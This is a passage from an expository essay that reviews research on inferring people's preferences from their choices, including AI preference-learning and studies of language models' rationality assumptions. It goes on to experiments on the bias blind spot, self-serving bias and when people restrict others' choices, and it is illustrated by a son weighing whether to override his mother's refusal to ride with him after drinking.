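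Someone can get a high score while choosing badly. A participant who always puts every point in account X gets a perfect score, although in many rounds Y would give her more points at the same odds. Choi and colleagues found 29 people who almost always chose the same end of the line. To catch such cases, they added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the accounts swapped, and tested the doubled set. The average score fell to 0.733.

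A low score also does not show what the person really wanted. The participant who took 20 and 40 in one round, then 40 and 20 in the next, may have slipped with the mouse or used a rule of thumb to save effort. Her preferences may also depend on something the experimenters did not record, such as the time of day or what she had come to expect. Even if she did make an error, the test shows that the two choices are inconsistent but not which one to discard.

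The test also assumes that only the points matter to participants. If a participant could care about which round she was in, any set of choices would be consistent, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's perfectly rational woman always wants to do whatever she is doing. The assumption is reasonable in an experiment about money, but much less safe for a passenger who may care who is driving, how he has behaved before and what her family would think.

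Even if a person's choices were perfectly consistent, inferring their preferences would still require assumptions. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Preference Identification*, imagine someone who always prefers larger numbers. An experimenter can ask him about any number of pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, excluding 0 and 1 themselves, and some smooth preference will fit every answer yet rank 0 above 1. The problem goes away if the experimenter can assume that more is better. That assumption works for money, but Chambers and colleagues point out that it makes no sense for things like schools, which people rank differently.

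Statistics about groups are even less informative about whether a given person is consistent. In an example from Caliari and Petri (2024), in *Irrational Random Utility Models*, half of a restaurant's customers prefer chicken to steak, half prefer steak to chicken, and nobody wants frogs' legs. A second restaurant's customers are all inconsistent. Half choose chicken over steak but switch to steak whenever frogs' legs are also on the menu, and the other half do the reverse. Both restaurants sell the same dishes in the same proportions from every menu. (Even the switching may be sensible. In the original story, by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, the diner takes frogs' legs on the menu as a sign of a good kitchen, and so trusts it with a steak.)

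### Building the errors into the model

If some assumption about the planner is unavoidable, researchers must choose which one to use. Programs that infer preferences have usually assumed that people choose the best option apart from random mistakes. This assumption works badly when people make systematic mistakes. For example, a man who smokes every day but wishes he could stop would look like someone who loves smoking.

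In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) gave their program a wider choice of explanations. It could infer that a person had false beliefs, or that she discounted the future in a way that made her change her mind. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the 30th day comes, she takes the $100 after all. In their example, people walk around a small map looking for lunch. Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, as though she knew she would give in.

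Evans and colleagues then gave their program three trips by one person, two to a doughnut shop and one to the café by the long route. A program that allowed only for random mistakes inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. Their program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% also said the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so they may have been evenly split. In a separate experiment, people who knew nothing about the walker's tastes or knowledge wrote their own explanations of a single trip. They mentioned tastes and false beliefs more often than temptation, and the program ranked the explanations similarly.

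This agreement shows that the program had captured some of the assumptions people make, but not that those assumptions are true, because the walkers were drawings on a map and had no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues wanted future work to find a better standard than human opinion.

One alternative is to study people's errors in tasks where the goal is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work of this kind, including a study that estimated people's driving skill by assuming they did not want to hit obstacles. The son could play a game with his mother in which the only aim is to win money, and see how she handles small risks. He would then have to assume that she makes the same errors about drivers who drink, which is doubtful if those errors come from grief. *Supervised Reward Inference* also reviews evidence that an observer who assumes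 the wrong model of how someone plans can badly misjudge that person's goals, even if the model is of the right general type.

Stronger assumptions about how a person chooses let an observer infer more about her preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning and whose choices, averaged over time, become about as good as the best she could have made. In general, an observer can learn only which action she most prefers in each situation, not how she ranks the rest. The observer can learn much more by assuming *Boltzmann rationality*, which means that people choose worse options less often, in a fixed mathematical relation to how much worse they are. The observer can then use her mistakes to infer how much more she values one option than another. If she picks one dish 73% of the time and another 27%, the first is worth about one unit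 more to her. But the paper notes that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know the exact value of every option, which real people do not.

### How rational people expect one another to be

People also seem to assume in ordinary life that others are nearly rational. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to predict which of two gambles people would choose in nearly 10,000 problems with recorded human answers. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average, while people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers came closer to what people had done.

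Part of that gap may not be irrationality, since a cautious person can sensibly take a sure $5 over a gamble that pays $6 on average. The other half of the study, which bears more directly on judging other people, had the models infer what someone liked from what that person had chosen. GPT-4o's inferences had a 0.97 correlation with those people made from the same choices, and both were close to what one would infer by assuming that the chooser was rational. People therefore seem to assume by default that a stranger has chosen rationally. This assumption can also mislead them. A neighbour who saw the father paying every month to insure his washing machine would probably conclude that he valued the cover, even if he had forgotten about it.

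Later studies of language models have mixed results, and most did not test how well models predict individual people's choices. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, had 20 models choose between gambles for themselves. Models trained for mathematical reasoning nearly always chose the gamble with the higher average payoff, and no leading model's choices had a correlation above 0.42 with those of 360 human participants. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational ones in tasks about beliefs. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that models playing the part of participants in business experiments are more rational on average than the real participants. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) tested predictions of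 individual people's lottery choices, and two OpenAI models made larger errors in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language. If someone asked a chatbot whether the mother was being irrational, the answer would depend on the model's assumptions about people.

### The dispute over purified preferences

Economists make a version of this argument about public policy. If people's choices contain errors, a government that wants to give people what they want cannot look only at what they choose. One response is to work out what they would choose without the errors and treat that as what they really want. Critics call this *preference purification*.

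Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), tried to judge what is better for a person without guessing at her hidden preferences. On their approach, one option is better for her than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. Where her choices conflict, the approach may give no ranking. An analyst can reduce the conflicts by discarding some choices, but only with evidence from outside the choices, such as signs that the person misread the options.

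Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised the wider project in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that it treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in that inner agent. Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front. He might just feel like eating whatever he sees first, without making a mistake. An economist may assume that he has one true preference, which the layout distorts, but perfect reasoning, attention and self-control would not tell him which to want.

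Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), argue that policymakers often choose between a person's conflicting preferences without good grounds. The woman in the earlier example prefers to wait for $110 when both dates are a month away, but takes the $100 when the day comes. Economists tend to count the patient preference as the real one and the impatient one as the error. The inconsistency alone doesn't show which preference is the error, and one could equally say that from a distance she underestimates how much she will enjoy having the money.

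A defender of purification can reply that some cases are less evenly balanced. A man who drinks weedkiller from a bottle labelled "lemonade" has clearly not revealed a taste for weedkiller. Bernheim and Rangel's rule correctly discards his choice, because there is evidence apart from the choice that he did not know what he was drinking. But the son's mother knew about the cocktail when she refused to ride, so he would need independent evidence of some other fault before he could discard her refusal. If he keeps quiet about the two beers and she gets into the car, the rule would discard that choice instead, because she did not know about the beers when she made it.

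## Experiments on how people judge bias in themselves and in others

The son is sure that grief has distorted his mother's view of the danger, but he is less inclined to ask whether two beers and a plane ticket have distorted his own. Psychologists call an influence a *bias* if it tends to push someone's judgements in a particular direction regardless of the evidence. People seem to notice biases more readily in others than in themselves. Pronin, Lin and Ross named this tendency in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). Anyone who overrides a chooser for being irrational is comparing the chooser's reasoning with his own, so it matters whether people can make that comparison fairly.

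### Rating oneself and rating others

In the first survey by Pronin and colleagues, 24 Stanford students read descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for one's successes while blaming circumstances for one's failures. The descriptions used neutral words like "tendency" instead of "bias". On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly), the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. Students at a selective university might have some reason to think they are less biased than the average American, so the researchers asked 30 others to compare themselves with their own classmates. The gap was smaller (5.05 against 5.85) and statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. In a third survey, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport also claimed to be less biased than the other people flying that day.

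Telling people about a bias seldom made them admit to it. In another study, 91 Stanford students compared themselves with the average Stanford student on six traits, including dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70–80% of people rate themselves this way, and predicted how they would score on the most accurate and objective measures available. Only 19 of the 79 (24%) expected a less flattering result. Another 63% stood by their ratings, and 13% thought they had been too modest.

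Many of these students may have been right, but they cannot all have been. If half of the 91 really were better than average, at most 46 of the 79 were right about themselves and at least 33 were wrong, but the ratings do not show which ones. Even when a group's ratings of itself are too high to be true of everyone in it, rating scales cannot show that any one member is wrong about himself, or about his mother. The son still has a reason to discount his own confidence, because most people feel less biased than others, including many who are wrong, so feeling that way is weak evidence that he is less biased.

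The researchers also had 20 pairs of students take what the students believed was a test of social intelligence, in which they matched photographs of people with written self-descriptions. The experimenter gave one member of each pair, chosen at random, a high score and the other a low score. In 15 of the pairs, the high scorer thought better of the test than the low scorer did. Everyone then read that people tend to trust tests on which they do well. On a 7-point scale, members of those 15 pairs rated the influence of the score on their partner's opinion at 4.30 and on their own at 3.57. Most of this difference came from the high scorers, who rated the influence on their partners at 5.00 and on themselves at 3.67.

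The scores were invented, so the low scorers were right to distrust them. They may still have distrusted the test only because they had scored badly. In that case, their partners were right that bias had produced the opinion, but wrong if they concluded that it was false. A judge can make the same mistake about a chooser, since someone with a distorted view of drink-driving may still be right to refuse a particular lift.

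Most of these samples were small. FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot* lists one replication, from 2021, with mixed results. People again rated themselves as less biased than others, by about one standard deviation, a large difference. In the replication's largest sample, 18% of 621 Americans conceded that they had rated their own traits too favourably. But people also claimed to have fewer ordinary shortcomings than others, such as procrastinating, by about a third of a standard deviation. Pronin and colleagues found no such difference in 2002 and suggested that people are franker about faults they can see in themselves. The replication supports a weaker version of this, that people flatter themselves less about those faults than about their biases.

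### Looking inward and looking at behaviour

One explanation of the blind spot is that people use different evidence for themselves and for others. A person checks himself for bias by examining his own thoughts and motives. Most biases cannot be detected this way, so he concludes that he is being fair. Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, argue that much of the mind is inaccessible to such examination, including processes involved in perception, personality and attitudes. When he judges another person, he cannot examine her thoughts, so he considers what she does and whether it suits her. The son can truthfully say that he feels sober and means his mother no harm. An observer would notice that a man who has been drinking and wants to catch a plane has decided that he is fit to drive.

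Pronin and Matthew Kugler tested this explanation in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007). Pronin describes their experiments in a chapter of *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology* (edited by Zanna, 2009). Pronin and Kugler gave people low scores on the social intelligence test and recorded them thinking aloud about whether the test was valid. Observers saw each person's score and opinion of the test, and attributed more bias to people who judged the test more harshly, with a correlation of 0.48. The test-takers' ratings of their own bias were not reliably related to how harsh they had been. Half of the observers also heard the recordings. They saw just as much bias as the other observers, although most of them believed the recordings were genuine.

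People seem to define bias differently for themselves and for others. Pronin and Kugler asked what it might mean to be biased at a roulette table after the ball has landed on red four times in a row. One possible answer was thinking that black is now due, and another was placing a large bet on black. The answer about thoughts was chosen by 68% of people when the question was about themselves, compared with 42% when it was about someone called Linda.

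Another experiment in the chapter changed what people found when they examined their own feelings. Students at a selective American university read about a plan to mark down applicants from the north-eastern United States by 20%. Nearly all the students opposed the plan, but it also irritated those from the north-east, who could take their irritation as a sign of bias. The questionnaire was on purple paper, and the experimenter told some students that other people had found the colour annoying. North-easterners who heard this reported less bias in themselves than those who didn't hear it, apparently because they blamed the paper for their irritation.

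If looking inward reassures people, they should be most confident about a judgement they have just made, because they can remember making it. *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot* (Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross, 2005) tested this with 99 Cornell students and forecasts about six events, such as getting lung cancer or finding an appealing job. Some students forecast their own futures and then judged how far wishful thinking had affected those forecasts. Others judged a fellow student's forecasts, or considered what they or the average student would say if asked. The students saw the least wishful thinking in forecasts they had just made themselves. When judging a fellow student's forecasts, they suspected more bias the further the forecasts were from what people expected a typical student to say (a correlation of 0.45). Their judgements of their own forecasts showed no such pattern (−0.01). People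 who admit to having biases in general may therefore still miss a bias in the judgement they are making.

Pronin and Kugler also tried to correct the mistake by having students read a short article about research showing that people are often unaware of what influences their behaviour. These students then rated themselves as no less biased than their classmates, while students who had read an unrelated article still rated themselves as less biased. This supports the explanation, but the article changed only how students rated themselves, and may not have made them any better at judging someone else.

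### Disagreement as a sign of bias

The other main explanation is *naive realism*, the assumption that one sees things as they are. A person who assumes this expects reasonable people with the same information to agree with him. If they disagree, he concludes that they are uninformed or biased. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (2004), argue that people see themselves and others differently because other people's judgements sometimes differ from their own.

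Ehrlinger and colleagues illustrate this with polls about the disputed US presidential election of 2000. Among George W. Bush's supporters, 94% thought the Supreme Court's ruling on the Florida recount was fair, compared with 17% of Al Gore's. Two-thirds of Gore's supporters thought the justices' political views had influenced the decision, but fewer than a third of Bush's supporters did. People's suspicions of bias depended heavily on whether they liked the ruling, though the polls do not show who was right about the justices.

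In two further experiments, Ehrlinger and colleagues found that people think their own connection to an issue helps them understand it, but that such a connection biases someone who disagrees with them. The mother could say that losing a relative taught her what drink-driving does, while her son says it made her unreasonable. He lost the same relative but does not seem to worry that the loss has affected his own judgement, perhaps by making him reluctant to think about the danger.

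Christensen's independence principle requires someone who infers bias from disagreement to have grounds other than their own reasoning about the disputed point. A naive realist infers bias without checking for such grounds.

Kennedy and Pronin (2008), in *When Disagreement Gets Ugly*, found that people saw those who disagreed with them as biased, and that this perception statistically accounted for how aggressively they proposed to deal with their opponents. To test whether the perception was a cause, Kennedy and Pronin prompted some participants to see their opponents as biased, and those participants responded with more conflict. The other side can then take the hostility as evidence of bias in turn, which Kennedy and Pronin call a "bias-perception conflict spiral". This might lead to an override, because people try to persuade someone they think is open to reasons, but persuasion seems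 pointless once they have decided she is biased. The son has already stopped expecting his mother to listen, so he considers not telling her.

Asking people to be fair may not help much. In *I AM Being Fair* (2006), Cynthia Frantz examined how people judge conflicts when they like one side better. Participants believed that their view was fair and that their liking had not influenced it, even when the experiment was designed so that it would. In the last of three studies, she explained this bias to participants and asked them to correct for it, but they still failed to.

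### Whether the blind spot is an error

Some people show a larger blind spot than others. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, developed a questionnaire to measure how large a person's blind spot is. They wrote 27 items, each describing a bias, and asked 172 people to rate themselves and the average American on each one from 1 to 7. A person's score is the average difference between the two ratings. They kept the 14 items that worked best together and had 83 of the participants answer these again eight days later to check whether their scores were stable.

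Scopelliti and colleagues found little sign that people with high scores were right to think themselves less biased, since scores appeared to be independent of intelligence and general decision-making ability. High scorers also gave less attention to other people's advice and benefited less from training meant to reduce a different bias. Someone who considers himself unusually objective may therefore judge no better than anyone else and be less willing to accept correction.

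In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) questioned whether the blind spot is an error. In two experiments with 1,057 people in total, participants rated themselves as less biased than others on all 18 biases studied. The researchers then compared three explanations for this.

The first explanation was that people with a larger blind spot are less biased. People who did better on a test of cognitive ability had a slightly larger blind spot, with a correlation of 0.20 in both experiments. But of the six biases that the second experiment tested, a larger blind spot was associated with less actual bias only for the *halo effect*, in which one good quality makes people think better of someone's other qualities. Mandel and colleagues rejected the explanation, and their conclusion agrees with what Scopelliti and colleagues found.

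Mandel and colleagues also tested Pronin and Kugler's explanation. They asked people how much they had tried to get inside their own head, or the average respondent's, and how much they had considered the way people in general behave. Pronin and Kugler had found that people relied more on the first method when judging themselves and more on the second when judging others. In the new experiment, people relied more on general behaviour in both cases, though the difference was smaller when they judged themselves. How much someone favoured introspection when judging himself explained only about 1% of the variation in the size of the blind spot. This is evidence against introspection as the main reason some people have a larger blind spot than others. It is weaker evidence against the experiments with recordings and purple paper, because those did not depend on people's reports of how they had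 reached their answers.

Mandel and colleagues thought their results best supported the third explanation, that the questionnaire itself produces the difference. Participants first read that people in general show a certain bias. When they then rate the average respondent, they repeat what they have just read. They have read nothing about whether they show the bias themselves, so they are free to rate themselves differently. In the first experiment, 74% of people gave others an average rating above the middle of the scale, but only 50% gave themselves one. Self-ratings also varied more from person to person.

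Neither result is decisive, because people who sincerely believed that others were more biased would also rate more of them above the middle. Self-ratings should vary more in any case, since each person is rating someone different, while everyone is rating the same average respondent. A more direct test would leave out the statement about people in general. In *People See More of Their Biases in Algorithms* (2024), Begum Celiktutan, Romain Cadario and Carey Morewedge took another approach. They showed people a set of decisions and attributed it either to the participant or to an algorithm trained on the participant's decisions. People saw more bias in the decisions attributed to the algorithm, even when the two sets were identical and they had a financial incentive to answer honestly. This result is hard to explain as participants repeating something they had read about people in general.

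Mandel and colleagues' explanation raises a problem for applying the blind spot to families. In the first survey of 2002, the Stanford students also rated one of their parents, and they considered the parent about as unbiased as themselves. They rated the average American as more biased than both. The evidence is weak because only 24 students took part, but it suggests that people may be fairer to someone they know well. The son may suspect his mother of bias less because of a general blind spot than because she disagrees with him about something he wants.

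### When the judge has something to gain

Experimenters can test whether a personal stake distorts people's judgement by assigning the stake at random. Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein review a series of such experiments in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). Pairs of students read the same file on a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from the driver who had hit him. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they bargained over a settlement for real money. If they failed to agree, both paid costs, and a judge's decision in the case determined what the motorcyclist got.

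Before bargaining, each student privately guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for a close guess, and named a settlement they considered fair. Students playing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 more than those playing the driver, and the settlement they considered fair was nearly $18,000 higher. Roles were assigned at random, so they must have caused the average difference. The bias also cost the students money, because it reduced their chance of the bonus and pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely to settle.

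The bias seems to arise partly while people take in the evidence. When students in another version read the file before learning their roles, the gap between their guesses fell from about $18,500 to about $7,000, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 28% to 6%. The son has known from the start that he wants to catch the plane, so whenever he has considered the risk of driving, he has had a reason to find it small.

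Outside the laboratory, Babcock, Xianghong Wang and Loewenstein asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which nearby districts were comparable to their own. The districts the unions listed paid salaries that were on average about $700 a year higher than those in the districts the boards listed. Strikes were more common where the two lists differed more. The roles were not randomly assigned, but the pattern is like the one in the lawsuit.

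What people stand to gain may also affect what they believe about others. In *Conveniently Upset* (2015), Rafael Di Tella and colleagues had people play a game in which one player could take tokens from another. The second player could accept a side payment that made him better off but left less for the two players combined. The experimenters let some of the first players take more tokens than others could, without telling the second players. Those who could take more did so, and were more likely to believe that the other player would accept the side payment. Di Tella and colleagues concluded that people think badly of others to excuse taking from them.

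Nadja Ging-Jehli, Florian Schneider and Roberto Weber disputed this in *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs* (2020). They repeated the experiment and also asked neutral people, who had nothing to gain, what they expected the second players to do. People with more to gain thought worse of the second players than people with less to gain did, but no worse than the neutral people did, so the stake had not made them unfairly cynical. A stake can therefore make someone judge another person less generously without making the judgement wrong, and checking whether it is wrong requires the opinion of someone with no stake.

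Babcock and Loewenstein also describe three attempts to remove the bias in the lawsuit experiment:

- Some students read about the bias before guessing the award. The gap did not shrink. They became better at predicting how biased the other side would be, but seemed to think they were immune themselves.
- Others wrote the most convincing essay they could for the other side. If anything, this made the gap wider.
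- A third group read about the bias and then listed the weaknesses in their own case. The gap between the two sides' guesses was less than $5,000, compared with nearly $22,000 among students who had not done this. Only 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35%.

The successful remedy made people look for specific problems with their own position. The son's list would include that he drank the beers he is assessing, that he wants to make the flight, and that he knows little about his mother's reasons. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Psychology* reports Pronin's view that the most effective defence is to limit one's exposure to information that might cause bias. This fits the finding that students judged the file more evenly if they did not yet know their role. Both remedies make it more likely that the two sides will respond to the same evidence, but neither shows which side is right.

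### Where outsiders do better

People can also overestimate how biased others are. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked married couples how much responsibility each spouse had for good and bad things in the marriage, and what they thought the other would say. People expected their spouses to claim too much credit and accept too little blame, an expectation Kruger and Gilovich called *naive cynicism* in their 1999 paper. But spouses tended to claim a little too much responsibility for good and bad things alike, probably because they remembered their own contributions better. Pronin, in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (2007), also concludes that people tend to recognise other people's biases and may overestimate them. *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict* found that opponents in the abortion debate exaggerated how far apart their opinions were.

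Outsiders sometimes predict a person's behaviour better than that person does. Before a charity flower sale at Cornell, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students whether they would buy a daffodil and whether their fellow students would. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), they report that 83% of students said they would buy at least one, and that students expected 56% of the others to do so. Only 43% did, so the students overestimated themselves by much more than they overestimated their peers.

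People also misjudge how long their own work will take. In 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their honours theses. The average forecast was 34 days, but the average thesis took about 55. According to the chapter in Zanna's volume, people were more accurate about how long others would take. When forecasting for themselves, they thought about how hard they intended to work and neglected how long similar work had taken them before.

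In both cases, outsiders did better because they relied less on intentions and more on how people usually behave, which required no special insight into the person. Such accuracy could support a judge's mismatch claim, for instance if a chooser says she will finish a course of treatment that most people abandon. It gives less support to the cause claim, because someone can predict what a person will do without knowing why she does it. It also does not establish what she wants. A friend can correctly predict that a student will not buy a daffodil without knowing whether she would like to be the sort of person who buys one.

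Who judges a person best also depends on the trait being judged. For *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), Simine Vazire had 165 students rate their own personalities, collected ratings from their friends and from strangers, and compared these with how the students behaved in laboratory tasks. The students were the best judges of traits such as anxiety, which others cannot easily see. Friends were better at judging intelligence and creativity, where people have strong reasons to flatter themselves. For more visible traits, such as talkativeness, all three groups did about equally well.

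On this evidence, the mother probably knows better than her son how frightened she would be in the car. He might be a better judge of how well she reasons about risk, but he has a plane to catch, and the friends in Vazire's study had no such stake in their judgments. His mother is the outsider when the question is whether he is fit to drive. He is relying on how sober he feels and how carefully he intends to drive, the kind of evidence that misled the students about their theses. She would do better to rely on how people usually drive after drinking that much, if he told her how much he had drunk.

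## Experiments in which people may restrict another person's choices

The son will catch his plane if he overrides his mother, so it is hard to tell how much his wish to catch it affects his opinion of her reasoning. Economists have run experiments in which one participant decides which options a stranger may have, and earns the same whatever he decides. If people still override others, self-interest cannot be the whole explanation.

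### Removing the impatient options

In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) assigned 303 participants at a laboratory in Cologne the role of judge. Each judge saw several menus of payments for a future participant, the chooser, and decided which options to make available. The judge had to leave at least one. One menu offered three options: nothing today and €15 in six months, €2 today and €9 in six months, or €4 today and €2 in six months. A chooser who takes the second option instead of the first gives up €6 in six months to get €2 today.

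Judges could also advise the chooser by writing her a message or by putting a red asterisk beside an option to show that a previous participant advised against it. Without these alternatives, a judge might have removed an option just to express an opinion about it. Judges also could not spare the chooser any temptation by removing an option, because she ranked all three options without knowing which were available. She then received the highest-ranked option that the judge had not removed.

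Even so, 15% of judges withheld the €2 and €9, and 31% withheld the €4 and €2. Only 5% withheld the €15. Across the four main menus, 38% of judges never removed anything, while 45% restricted at least one menu and always did so by removing the most impatient options. Judges were also about 3 percentage points more likely to withhold an impatient option for each additional euro it cost the chooser. The judges who never removed anything advised against impatient options about as often as the others did.

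These rates are a poor guide to how often people would override a relative's choices, because the sums were small and the judges never met the choosers. Someone who withholds €4 from a stranger does little harm and will not have to see her afterward.

### What the judges thought they were correcting

When judges restricted a menu, they said the restricted version was better for the chooser in 65% of cases and equally good in 9%. In the remaining 26% they said the full menu was better, which is puzzling, since a judge who thinks a restriction is harmful has no paternalistic reason to impose it. Some may have misunderstood the question. One judge who removed options explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself." Another, who removed none, wrote, "I will not dictate anyone's choice, even though I have a strong opinion."

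Some judges may have restricted choices because they were bored or enjoyed being in control. To test this, Ambuehl and colleagues designed rounds in which the chooser received both payments on the same day, one in euros and the other in an invented currency. Only the chooser knew the exchange rate, so the judge had no grounds for saying the chooser valued the currency wrongly. Judges restricted the menu and called the restriction helpful in 12% of these rounds, compared with 26% of the ordinary ones. Much of the restricting therefore seems to have depended on disapproval of impatience.

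Economists often attribute impatience to *present bias*, the tendency to give too much weight to what is available immediately. It could explain why the woman in the earlier example changes her mind and takes the $100. Present bias would let a judge make a specific claim about the cause of the choice: the chooser wants the €4 because she can have it now, and she would choose differently if she couldn't.

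Delaying all the payments can test whether judges have this in mind. In the standard model, a person multiplies the value of anything not immediate by a factor β, in addition to an ordinary discount δ for a long wait. Suppose an option pays x early and y six months later. If x comes today, the option is worth x + βδy to her. If both payments come a week later, neither is immediate, and the option is worth β(x + δy), ignoring the ordinary discount for one week. The table gives these values for an invented chooser with β = 0.3 and δ = 0.9.

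| Option | Value if the early payment comes today | Value if both payments come a week later |
|---|---|---|
| €0 early, €15 later | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| €2 early, €9 later | 4.43 | 3.03 |
| €4 early, €2 later | 4.54 | 1.74 |

This chooser takes the €4 if she can have it today. With the delay, β reduces the value of every payment by the same factor, so it no longer affects which option she prefers. She therefore waits for the €15. A judge who restricted her only because of present bias would now have no reason to do so.

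Ambuehl and colleagues added a one-week delay to one menu for each judge. With the delay, the judges chose more patiently for themselves and expected choosers to do the same, but they did not restrict less. Their limits were slightly stricter, though the difference could be due to chance, and they were more likely to think that their restrictions helped. They seem to have disapproved of impatience whether or not temptation had caused it. A judge who considers impatience a mistake even without temptation is making a claim about how much the future should matter to the chooser, and may be disagreeing with the chooser's values rather than identifying faulty reasoning.

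The judges did care how choosers felt about their own impatience. In some rounds, they knew whether the chooser had described herself as patient or impatient, and whether she was happy with this or often regretted her decisions. On a menu where the largest early payment was €5, judges allowed impatient choosers with regrets about 31 cents less than impatient choosers who were happy. This is sensible, since regret is some evidence that the chooser is failing by her own standard.

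### Projecting one's own ideals

A judge who knows little about the chooser may use himself as a guide. Ambuehl and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. In *mistakes-projective paternalism*, a judge who often takes the early money and regrets it assumes that others have the same weakness and tries to protect them from it. If this were common, impatient judges would tend to be the strictest. In *ideals-projective paternalism*, a judge assumes that others share his ideals or ought to, so patient judges would be the strictest.

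Patient judges were the strictest. Among those who restricted at all, the most patient judges capped the early payment about €1 lower than the least patient did. The researchers had measured each judge's patience online three to six days earlier, using choices that were hard to compare with the later menus, so judges could not easily have copied their earlier answers.

In another task, every judge had to pick one option for the chooser. Patient judges again picked more patient options, and judges who had never restricted anyone picked similarly to those who had. People who don't restrict others may therefore have much the same opinions about what is good for others as people who do, and differ mainly in being less willing to enforce those opinions.

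The pattern also appeared in opinions about real policies. Participants in Germany said whether Switzerland should raise its taxes on alcohol and tobacco, which they would not normally pay themselves. Smokers were less likely to support the tobacco tax, and people who often drank heavily were less likely to support the alcohol tax. Judges who had set tighter limits in the laboratory gave more support to such policies.

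Schroeder, Waytz and Epley (2017) found that people favour restrictions for others that they would decline for themselves, apparently because they think others are less able to manage without the restrictions. One would expect this of people who also consider themselves less biased than others. The finding fits the Cologne results too, because a patient judge who forbids someone else to take the early money imposes a rule that would never stop him from doing what he wanted.

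Judges also showed *false consensus*, the tendency to overestimate how far other people share one's own preferences. When judges predicted what ten unrestricted participants would choose, the least patient judges expected them to take about €1.30 more in early payments than the most patient judges expected, although all the judges were predicting the same people's choices. A patient judge who thinks hardly anyone wants the early money will also think that forbidding it does very little harm.

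Judges who restricted menus expected their limits to change the choices of 9.5% of people on average, but the limits affected only 5.6%. Most judges overestimated how many people they would affect. Patient and impatient judges expected to affect about the same share of people, but the patient judges' limits affected more. Among the most patient quarter of these judges, 29.5% underestimated their effect and so interfered more than they intended, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter.

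Most judges overestimated their effect because judges as a group thought impatience was more common than it was. They expected 19% of unrestricted people to take the least patient option, but only 8% of a comparable group did. Ambuehl and colleagues warn that part of this gap may come from a general tendency to spread guesses too evenly. In a further test, telling judges how people had actually chosen reduced neither the false consensus nor the projection.

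### Ignorance as a reason to interfere

Mill argued that an officer may stop a man from crossing an unsafe bridge if the man does not know that it is unsafe. Grossmann (2024) tested whether people restrict others for this reason in *Knowledge and Freedom*. One person, the chooser, had to pick between a safe sum and a lottery that had a 20% chance of paying nothing but was worth €1 more on average. Another person, the judge, knew the odds and could let the chooser decide or impose one of the options.

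In the first experiment, the chooser saw between zero and 1,000 sample draws from the lottery, or learned the exact odds. Judges intervened less often the more she knew. In the second experiment, with 600 judges, 22% intervened when the chooser knew nothing about the odds and about 8% when she knew them exactly.

When the chooser was equally likely to know the odds or to know nothing, 31% of judges intervened. If they were responding only to her ignorance, one would expect a rate between 8% and 22%. Grossmann offers no firm explanation for the difference. Every judge faced this case after the other two, so the order may have affected the result.

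If ignorance is the problem, the judge can often solve it by telling the chooser what she needs to know. *Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) compared informing people with taking away their choice. The judges were 8,004 American adults. Each chooser could take $4 or a gamble with equal chances of $10 and nothing. She was wrong about the odds and was going to gamble, but would have preferred the $4 if she had known the true odds. The judge knew all of this. Some judges could take away her choice and give her the $4, while others could tell her the true odds and let her choose.

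Either intervention would lead her to the $4, but about 87% of judges were willing to inform her and only about a third were willing to take away her choice. In half of the cases, the judge knew that the chooser had miscalculated the odds herself. All four claims in a charge of irrationality were then true: she preferred the $4, gambling served that preference badly, faulty reasoning was the cause, and the judge's alternative was better. The experimenters had told the judge all of this, so he did not have to infer it, yet about two-thirds of judges still declined to override her.

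In the other half of the cases, the chooser reasoned soundly but someone had given her the wrong odds. The share of judges who took away her choice was 30%, only slightly lower than the 33.5% when she reasoned badly, though this distinction should matter to a judge who thinks that irrationality in particular justifies an override. Most people seem to care much more about how they would interfere than about whether the chooser reasoned badly or was misinformed.

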